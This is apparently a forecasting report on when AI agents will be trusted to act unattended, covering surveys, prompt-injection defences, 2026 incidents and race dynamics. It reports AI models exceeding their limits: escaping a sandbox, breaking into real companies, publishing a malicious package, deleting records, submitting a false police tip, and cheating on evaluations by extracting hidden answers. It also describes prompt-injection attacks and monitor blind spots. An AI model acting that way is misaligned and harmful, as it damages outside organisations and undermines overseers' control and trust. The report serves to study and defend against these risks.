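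### How the questions compare with the thresholds

None of these surveys measures the first threshold for routine use, because none included a question about changes that agents make to outside systems without approval. VentureBeat asked about code and system changes, and Caylent about engineering and cloud operations, so both mainly cover what agents do inside a company's own systems. Docker found that most deployments were still internal. KPMG's and Deloitte's adoption figures don't show who approves which agent actions.

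The TCS question comes closer because it mentions sign-off, but it can misclassify companies in both directions. The furniture group with the Friday timber order passes the first threshold but would answer no, because purchasing is a single function. A group that let an agent move budgets between departments without approval would answer yes, even if the agent never used an outside system.

Two surveys bear on the second threshold, which counts unapproved actions outside software. Genpact asked about most actions, but its survey counts organisations rather than actions. *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people verified more than two thirds of the decisions covered by a survey from the software company Dynatrace. Similarly, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February logs. Both figures include technical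 work, and a person may verify a decision after the agent has acted on it. Even so, they suggest that most agent actions still involved a person at the start of 2026.

The surveys in the table ask companies only about their own use of agents, so they have no bearing on the third threshold.

A better survey question for the first threshold would be: "In the past week, did any of your agents place an order, send a message or change a record in another organisation's system without a person approving that action?" It specifies the actions and the period, and respondents would not need to agree on what "autonomous" means.

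### What executives expect, and what holds them back

Executives expect agents to spread quickly. In a global survey for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. According to News Anyway, 23% expected extensive use and 5% full integration, which leaves 46% expecting only moderate use. TechIntelPro dates the survey to August and September 2025, before many of the recent gains in agents' abilities.

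In Deloitte's US survey, 61% of leaders expect agents to power most of their processes within four years, and 61% expect most of their agents to be largely autonomous, with people mainly overseeing them. News Anyway also reports that 61% expect most of their processes to run with little or no human involvement by 2030, but this merges the two answers. The share expecting both could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. A leader who expects only the first may expect every department to use agents that still need human approval to make payments.

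Of the same leaders, 25% expect most of their agents to coordinate across functions within two years, and 58% expect it within four. The median respondent therefore expects this to happen between 2028 and 2030.

When Deloitte asked companies what prevents them from scaling up agents, 72% cited the lack of unified, accessible data, 70% an inability to trust and govern agents, and 67% the cost and complexity of integration. Problems with data and integration matter most for agents that need a company's internal records. An agent that closes the monthly accounts needs far more of those records than one that buys oak, so unattended purchasing could spread before a company has organized its databases.

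Lack of trust may also delay deployment less than executives suggest. Boomi's *86% Of Enterprises Have Deployed AI Agents. Just 34% Trust Them* (2026) reports that 86% of organisations had moved past the pilot stage, although only 34% trusted their agents' actions. In Monte Carlo's survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation had deployed agents before it felt fully prepared. Forecasters who assume that executives must trust agents before deploying them could therefore predict a date that is too late.

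### How earlier plans turned out

The best test of executives' plans would be to return to the same companies later. The available comparisons are looser, but they suggest that companies often expect to move faster than they do. In Deloitte's global survey of late 2025, a quarter of companies had moved a significant share of their AI experiments into production, and more than half expected to get there within months, according to Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*. By the following spring, 42% of the companies in Deloitte's US survey were still testing agents or had only a few running. (The earlier question covered all AI, and the later survey covered agents in one country.)

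VentureBeat's results suggest the same thing, but only weakly, because the respondents changed between June and August. In June, 33% were building towards allowing unreviewed changes. If they had finished at an even pace over the year, the share allowing such changes would have reached about 40% by August, but it was 27%.

Refusals have not lasted well either, as product chiefs showed when they changed their minds in 2025. Since then, adoption has grown mainly at large companies. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* cites McKinsey surveys in which the share of companies using agents at scale rose in a year from 27% to 40% among big companies and from 21% to 22% among smaller ones.

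Some companies also give up on agents after deploying them. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* cites a survey by the communications company Sinch that found a rollback rate of 74%, while 62% had agents in production. In SnapLogic's survey, 54% had abandoned AI projects because their business value was unclear. Surveys would miss these reversals if they covered only whether a company had ever deployed an agent.

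Forecasters will be able to check two more sets of plans in 2027. Respondents to VentureBeat's June survey planned to allow unreviewed changes by June 2027, and Genpact's respondents expected to scale up agents within 17 months on average, or by about September 2027.

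## What security tests and incidents show

Companies that plan to let agents work without review by mid-2027 are assuming that strangers will not easily take control of those agents. Security researchers test that assumption by attacking agents. In 2026 AI companies also disclosed cases in which their own agents broke into other organisations' systems with no attacker involved. These tests and incidents show how dangerous routine use in open environments would be if it began today. They are less direct evidence of when it will begin, because people often adopt products before they are safe.

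### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command to the database separately from what the visitor typed. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and other text. The model receives the workshop owner's request for oak and the merchant's web page as one stream of text. Training can make it less likely to follow an instruction on the page, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

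The NCSC warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and tells defenders to concentrate on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to be more optimistic, said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

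OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals find them. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that when the agent later read the inbox, it sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks.

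The agent could send that letter because it had permission to send any email. Users tend to grant broad permissions because they can't predict which specific ones a job will need. The oak order alone requires web access, an email account and a way to pay.

Agents that work together can also pass errors to one another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how one agent may extract the wrong account from a conversation and a second may act on it, assuming it is right. A person who approves the action may not notice the error, because approval screens often show a short description such as "update customer record" and hide the steps that other agents will take.

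Nguyen and colleagues also scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The frameworks did worst on unpredictable agent behaviour, averaging 1.23 on a three-point scale, below the minimum of 2 that the researchers expected. A generative model drafted the list of threats and an expert reviewed it, so the list describes possible threats without measuring how often they occur.

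### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack programming agents as they stood in July 2026. The testers used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of their 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. The same attacks succeeded 42 times in 720 (5.83%) against the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex.

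After 720 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.4%, if the attempts are independent. These attempts probably weren't independent, because the testers tried each scenario ten times on average. If a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would rise to about 4%.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that less than three weeks after Anthropic announced the result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. Both results can be right, because Trajectory Labs measured an average over a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker searches for one that works and uses only that one. The success rate of the best available attack therefore matters more than the average, and a fixed list may not include that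 attack.

Even a low success rate becomes a serious risk when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
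| 5.83% (the Codex result) | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to get the same result. Extra attempts take little effort on the open web, because a fraudster writes a page once and every agent that reads it is another attempt. If 10,000 shopping agents read the page and 1% obey it, the fraudster controls about 100 of them.

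Real attempts are not fully independent. If an agent always reacts to a given trick the same way, repeating the trick gains the attacker nothing. The formula fits best when an attacker keeps changing the trick or reaches many different agents.

The Trajectory Labs figures also come from programming agents, which spend much of their time reading their owner's files. A browser agent reads strangers' text at almost every step, so it gives attackers many more chances per job. Fortune reported that Brave, a browser maker, warned in 2025 that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

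### What the defences cost

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 274 papers, finds that no single type of defence does well on robustness, coverage, cost and scale together. Stronger protection consistently makes agents slower and more expensive to run. Most of the defences target injection, and far fewer deal with malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. There is also little research on attacks that travel through messages between agents, so the third threshold, where businesses deal daily with strangers' agents, has the least evidence.

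The simplest defence is to restrict what an agent may do. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the NCSC tells developers to limit the damage a model can cause and to treat it as a "confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

Suppose the workshop's agent reads 40 merchants' pages for each weekly order, one page in 100 contains an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. Over a year the agent reads 2,080 pages, and the chance of at least one successful attack is about 19%. If a successful attack can take no more than $200, the expected loss is about $40 a year. The $200 limit also prevents the agent from buying a $900 batch of oak without asking. These inputs are invented, and Rehberger's result shows how far wrong the 1% could be.

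As this arithmetic shows, an owner can start using an agent before prompt injection is completely fixed, provided the loss is small enough to bear. That is the best answer to The Decoder, which argues that prompt injection could be a showstopper for autonomous agents and that automated shopping is unlikely to work safely. The Decoder rightly objects to OpenAI's comparison with scams, because people can learn to recognise a scam, but only the developer can fix a model. A spending limit caps the loss from payments but doesn't protect against a leaked customer list or a letter sent in the owner's name, so agents may well routinely make payments unattended before they handle correspondence that way.

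Another defence separates untrusted text from the agent that holds the permissions. One agent reads the merchants' pages but can return only fixed fields, such as price, thickness and delivery date. The paying agent never receives a stranger's sentences, so an instruction has very few ways to reach it. The fixed fields also leave out useful information, such as a merchant's remark that half the boards are still damp. This defence works well for comparing prices but badly for haggling, which consists of free text from a stranger. Agents that negotiate with other agents would have to give up much of this protection.

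Automated approval, as in auto mode, is less inconvenient but lets some dangerous actions through. The AI safety firm Apollo Research inserted attacks into real coding sessions, and after a round of fixes, auto mode still missed 7% of new attacks. The protection is weaker if text that fools the agent also tends to fool the reviewing model.

After Anthropic published its results, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still wanted more independent confirmation, and said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That is the safest choice, but an agent restricted in this way couldn't carry out most of the oak order.

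Each of these defences also puts an obstacle between the agent and its goal. In several incidents in 2026, agents that met an obstacle looked for a way around it.

### Intrusions into real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its own. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January.

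| Claude model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | In a preliminary assessment, no more severe than the other cases |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four runs | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software | Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
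| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Gained access to the company's systems, then stopped when it concluded they were real |

All four models were doing hacking exercises that required them to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the exercises. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

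Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of the three cases in its July report, and about seven months to discover the January case. The two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the causes. In July it considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything was a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The company found no sign that the model had goals beyond the exercise or had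 tried to hide what had happened.

The July report had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest it covered, stopped by itself. In reruns that model usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a substantial improvement, but a simulation can't show how often they would do so on the real internet.

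Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three cases that Anthropic studied in depth, and its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier.

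Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the agent to attack anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In that case, however, AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

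### Government websites and a false police tip

The cases Anthropic disclosed in October were milder but closer to everyday work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their web tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

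Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a scientific tool hosted by a university. It found a weakness in a script and used it to run commands on the university's server, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The same tendency to try another approach helps an agent finish a long programming task. In the oak order, it could lead an agent that hits its spending limit to split one purchase into five.

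On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted made-up information to a Philadelphia site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the case 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police had noticed nothing before then.

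Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair for the ones it describes. But in Philadelphia, a spam filter limited the harm, not Anthropic's controls or the agent's judgment. If an agent sent a similar fabricated message to a small timber merchant, there might be no filter to stop it.

### What attackers can now do

AISI's December 2026 test of a simulated company network is evidence about the people who might attack agents and the businesses that agents deal with. The network, called Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional research company and had strong security controls. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI did not plant a way in, as it had in its earlier test network. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra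 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 GPT-6.2 Astra runs.

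The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because of technical problems, and OpenAI's safeguards were disabled. The simulation also lacked the cloud services that real companies rely on heavily. The NCSC's Peter Haigh called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

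The result is still bad news for open environments. The workshop can guard well against fake shops by telling its agent to deal only with five merchants it has known for years. But if an attacker can cheaply break into one of those merchants and change its web page, the agent will read hostile text on a site it trusts. AISI did not test prompt injection on this network, but models that are better at hacking give attackers more places to try it.

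Agents may also cause such break-ins without an attacker directing them. A September evaluation by AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a victim through software or suppliers it relies on, as the Mythos 5 package did.

### Have incidents delayed routine use?

The incidents led laboratories to change their testing and training. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review found suspicious records. In October it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, and it moved some public tests offline. It also began removing training environments that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)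 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training and slowed some releases, but that "neither is stopping".

Customer settings, by contrast, moved further from per-action approval despite the disclosures. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code two weeks after Anthropic's first report, and the company announced its extension to most Claude apps within weeks of the October disclosures. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the worst incidents involved models without the safeguards that customers get.

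It is unclear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures, in late July, made companies restrict their agents. The drop in VentureBeat's August survey came just after them, but it may only reflect a change in respondents. Answering the question would require usage logs from before and after the disclosures.

None of the cases described here cost large numbers of customers money, and an incident that did could have a much greater effect. Willison has predicted that coding agent security will have a "challenger disaster" in 2026, a reference to the 1986 space shuttle accident that grounded the fleet for more than two years. A forecaster should therefore treat security incidents as a small chance of a long delay rather than add a few months to every estimate.

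### Why reported incidents are a biased sample

Disclosed incidents come mostly from companies that keep detailed records, search them and publish the results. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it overlooked a set of records from runs with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no further cases as serious. Harm by agents in ordinary businesses is probably under-reported, because a business such as a furniture workshop keeps no such archive, and the organisations Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

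The published cases also overstate some dangers, because testers had removed safeguards and told the models to hack something. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. This rate is valuable because few incident reports give the total number of runs, but it comes from hacking exercises and would be a poor estimate of how often agents cause intrusions while shopping.

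Counts over time can mislead as well. The disclosures clustered between July and October 2026, but the incidents go back to January, and Anthropic started looking for them only after OpenAI's announcement. A plot of incidents by disclosure date would appear to show a sudden rise in misbehaviour, but it would mostly reflect when companies began to search.

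## How commercial pressure affects the time for security work

After the incidents of 2026, AI companies changed how they test their models but kept releasing more autonomous products. A common explanation is that a company loses customers if it stops to secure its agent and its competitors don't. If so, competition makes routine use arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare for it.

### A model of a race

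Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

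A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when:

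s = μ / (e × n), with a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when two teams compete and 0.2 when five compete. Teams are less cautious when they have more rivals because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

Close competition also reduces safety when rivals can see each other's capability. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.4 ahead keeps a safety level of 0.4, because the runner-up could catch up only by dropping every precaution, and would then be certain to cause a disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level also falls to 0.1.

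The table shows the probability of disaster that the formulas give when μ = 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals' progress. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks.

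The results depend heavily on μ, which sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, capability varies widely, so a team gains little by dropping precautions. Five teams with full enmity and no information about capabilities all choose full safety once μ reaches 5. Adding rivals can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, enmity (e) is 0.5 and μ is 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

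Losing one round matters much less to companies that sell agents than to the teams in the model, because the second-best shopping agent can still earn money and its maker can try again next month. Precautions also don't always slow a company down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* points out that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all. An agent that keeps paying fake timber merchants is a bad product, so its maker has a strong reason to fix it before launch.

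However, that only covers failures that customers notice and blame on the maker. In the model, the team that causes a disaster loses everything. A software company can often leave others to bear the loss, which makes it less cautious than the model predicts.

### Why software companies ship first

Companies were releasing insecure software long before AI agents. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) attributes this to three features of the market. A product becomes more useful to each customer as others adopt it, the first copy costs far more to produce than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so companies benefit from entering early. Anderson considered it perfectly rational for a company to release a product quickly and fix its problems in later versions.

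A new platform also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges. Similarly, an agent with full access to its owner's email, browser and bank card is useful on the first day, while one that needs separate permission for each merchant takes effort to set up.

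Customers might pay more for a secure product if they could recognise one. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a workshop owner comparing two shopping agents can see what each costs and how fast it works, but not how it reacts to a malicious web page, so the maker of the safer agent will find it hard to charge extra.

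Independent testing can solve this problem if the tester has no reason to please the seller. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated the products it would rely on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the seller pays a commercial laboratory for the evaluation, and Anderson argues that sellers look for the most lenient one. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and did not think the scheme had worked in any of them.

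His best evidence concerns cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security. This was not a controlled experiment, since countries differ in other ways, but they used much the same technology and differed in who paid for failures.

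Harm to outsiders is even harder to prevent. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might spend $100 to protect their own computer from viruses but not $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. If the workshop's agent floods a merchant with false enquiries, the workshop and the agent's maker may both pay nothing. This problem matters most once businesses deal with strangers' agents every day.

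Better tools do not remove the incentive to release software before it is secure. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore's view that programmers could write more secure software than ten years earlier but had little economic reason to. Browser agents fit this pattern. OpenAI released Atlas while prompt injection was still unsolved, and has strengthened its defences since.

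### How late a defence arrives

The time for security work is an interval, so its length is a matter of subtraction:

margin = months from first trials to routine use + months of research before the first trials − months to develop and adopt the defence

If agents go from first trials to routine use in 12 months, and a defence takes 18 months to develop and adopt, then a defence started at the time of the first trials will be in place six months after agents become routine.

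Suppose the defence is a way for merchants to verify whom an agent is buying for. Engineers need 8 months to develop it, and merchants need another 10 to install it. The table shows how the margin changes with the pace of development and installation. All the figures are invented.

| What changes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 + 0 − 18 | 6 months late |
| Companies take 18 months to reach routine use | 18 + 0 − 18 | On time |
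| Research starts 6 months before the first trials | 12 + 6 − 18 | On time |
| Engineers develop the defence in half the time | 12 + 0 − 14 | 2 months late |
| Merchants also install it in half the time | 12 + 0 − 9 | 3 months early |
| Routine use and development both take half as long, but installation still takes 10 months | 6 + 0 − 14 | 8 months late |

The last row is the most worrying because defences can arrive later relative to routine use even if AI speeds up both their development and the spread of agents. This can happen because thousands of merchants have to install them. A defence inside the agent avoids this delay. For example, Anthropic's switch to auto mode reached Claude Code users in a single update.

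A month's delay also leaves more use unprotected when use is growing. If the number of unattended agents doubles every three months, a defence that is six months late leaves three times as much use unprotected as one that is three months late. Speeding up a defence is therefore worthwhile even if it will still miss the date.

Security research can start before the first trials without any company slowing down. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend designing defences early and staging attacks in closed test environments before release. These tests work best for dangers they can reproduce. They are less useful against fraudsters who adapt to a popular agent, because those fraudsters will appear only once it is popular.

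### How long OpenAI's testers had

The best-known evidence that competition has shortened safety testing is from April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had only days. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

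The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. Some tests used "checkpoints", which are unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by first giving the model extra training to bring out what it can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models.

OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety policy.

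Automation reduces the time needed to run tests much more than the time needed to interpret them. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its time-horizon evaluations should in theory take about a day. In practice, the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

If OpenAI cut testing from six months to a week and released the model that much sooner, defenders lost nearly six months to prepare. In the worked example, a defence that would have been ready just in time would be almost six months late. The loss is smaller if nobody would have used the extra time to develop defences, or if customers took longer to trust a model released early.

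OpenAI's later record is mixed. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release that June, it had access to the finished model, a second version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning, so the checkpoint complaint did not apply. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts, so the result was hard to interpret even though it arrived on schedule. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post.

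By November, OpenAI was giving some evaluators much longer access. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to check, among other things, whether training rewards models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

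Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman made that promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. Rivalry can therefore push companies towards more testing as well as less, at least when the testing is public enough to earn them credit.

### Four models in seven weeks

It has also become hard for outside testers to keep up with new releases. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At one to two weeks per evaluation, a team like METR's would need four to eight weeks to test the four in turn, during which it could not test any other company's models. METR says it cannot promise to cover every notable release, and its list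 of recent models without a published time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

This comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. METR's evaluation measures ability, not security, and Google also tests its own models. Neon scored only one point higher than its predecessor Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index, so much of what testers learned about Carbon probably still applied. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google says Neon kept Carbon's level of protection against prompt injection. If defences carry over between models, a company can release quickly without restarting its security work each time. Someone still has to check that they do, because a one-point difference in ability is little evidence of how a model reacts to a hostile web page.

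Google's launch of Neon looks like ordinary price competition. Artificial Analysis found that Neon did programming tasks about as well as Claude Fable 5.2, at $6.86 per task compared with $15.47. Customers can check that difference on their first invoice, but they have no comparable way to check whether Google tested Neon for long enough.

However, companies might be releasing models faster even if they had no rivals, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted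 most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

If models changed twice as fast, they would change as much during an 11-week investigation as they used to in 22 weeks. Evaluators would have to work twice as fast to keep their findings as current as before. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers. A company willing to wait for an independent test might therefore also have to wait for evaluators to become available.

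### Promises to stop

Some companies have said in advance when they would slow down. OpenAI says in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) explains in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that a model reaches this level in hacking if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

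After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed this threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the policy, but noted that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

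A similar dispute had arisen in February, when safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its policy required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. Johnson argued in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack, which had reportedly operated by themselves for days, clearly had this ability.

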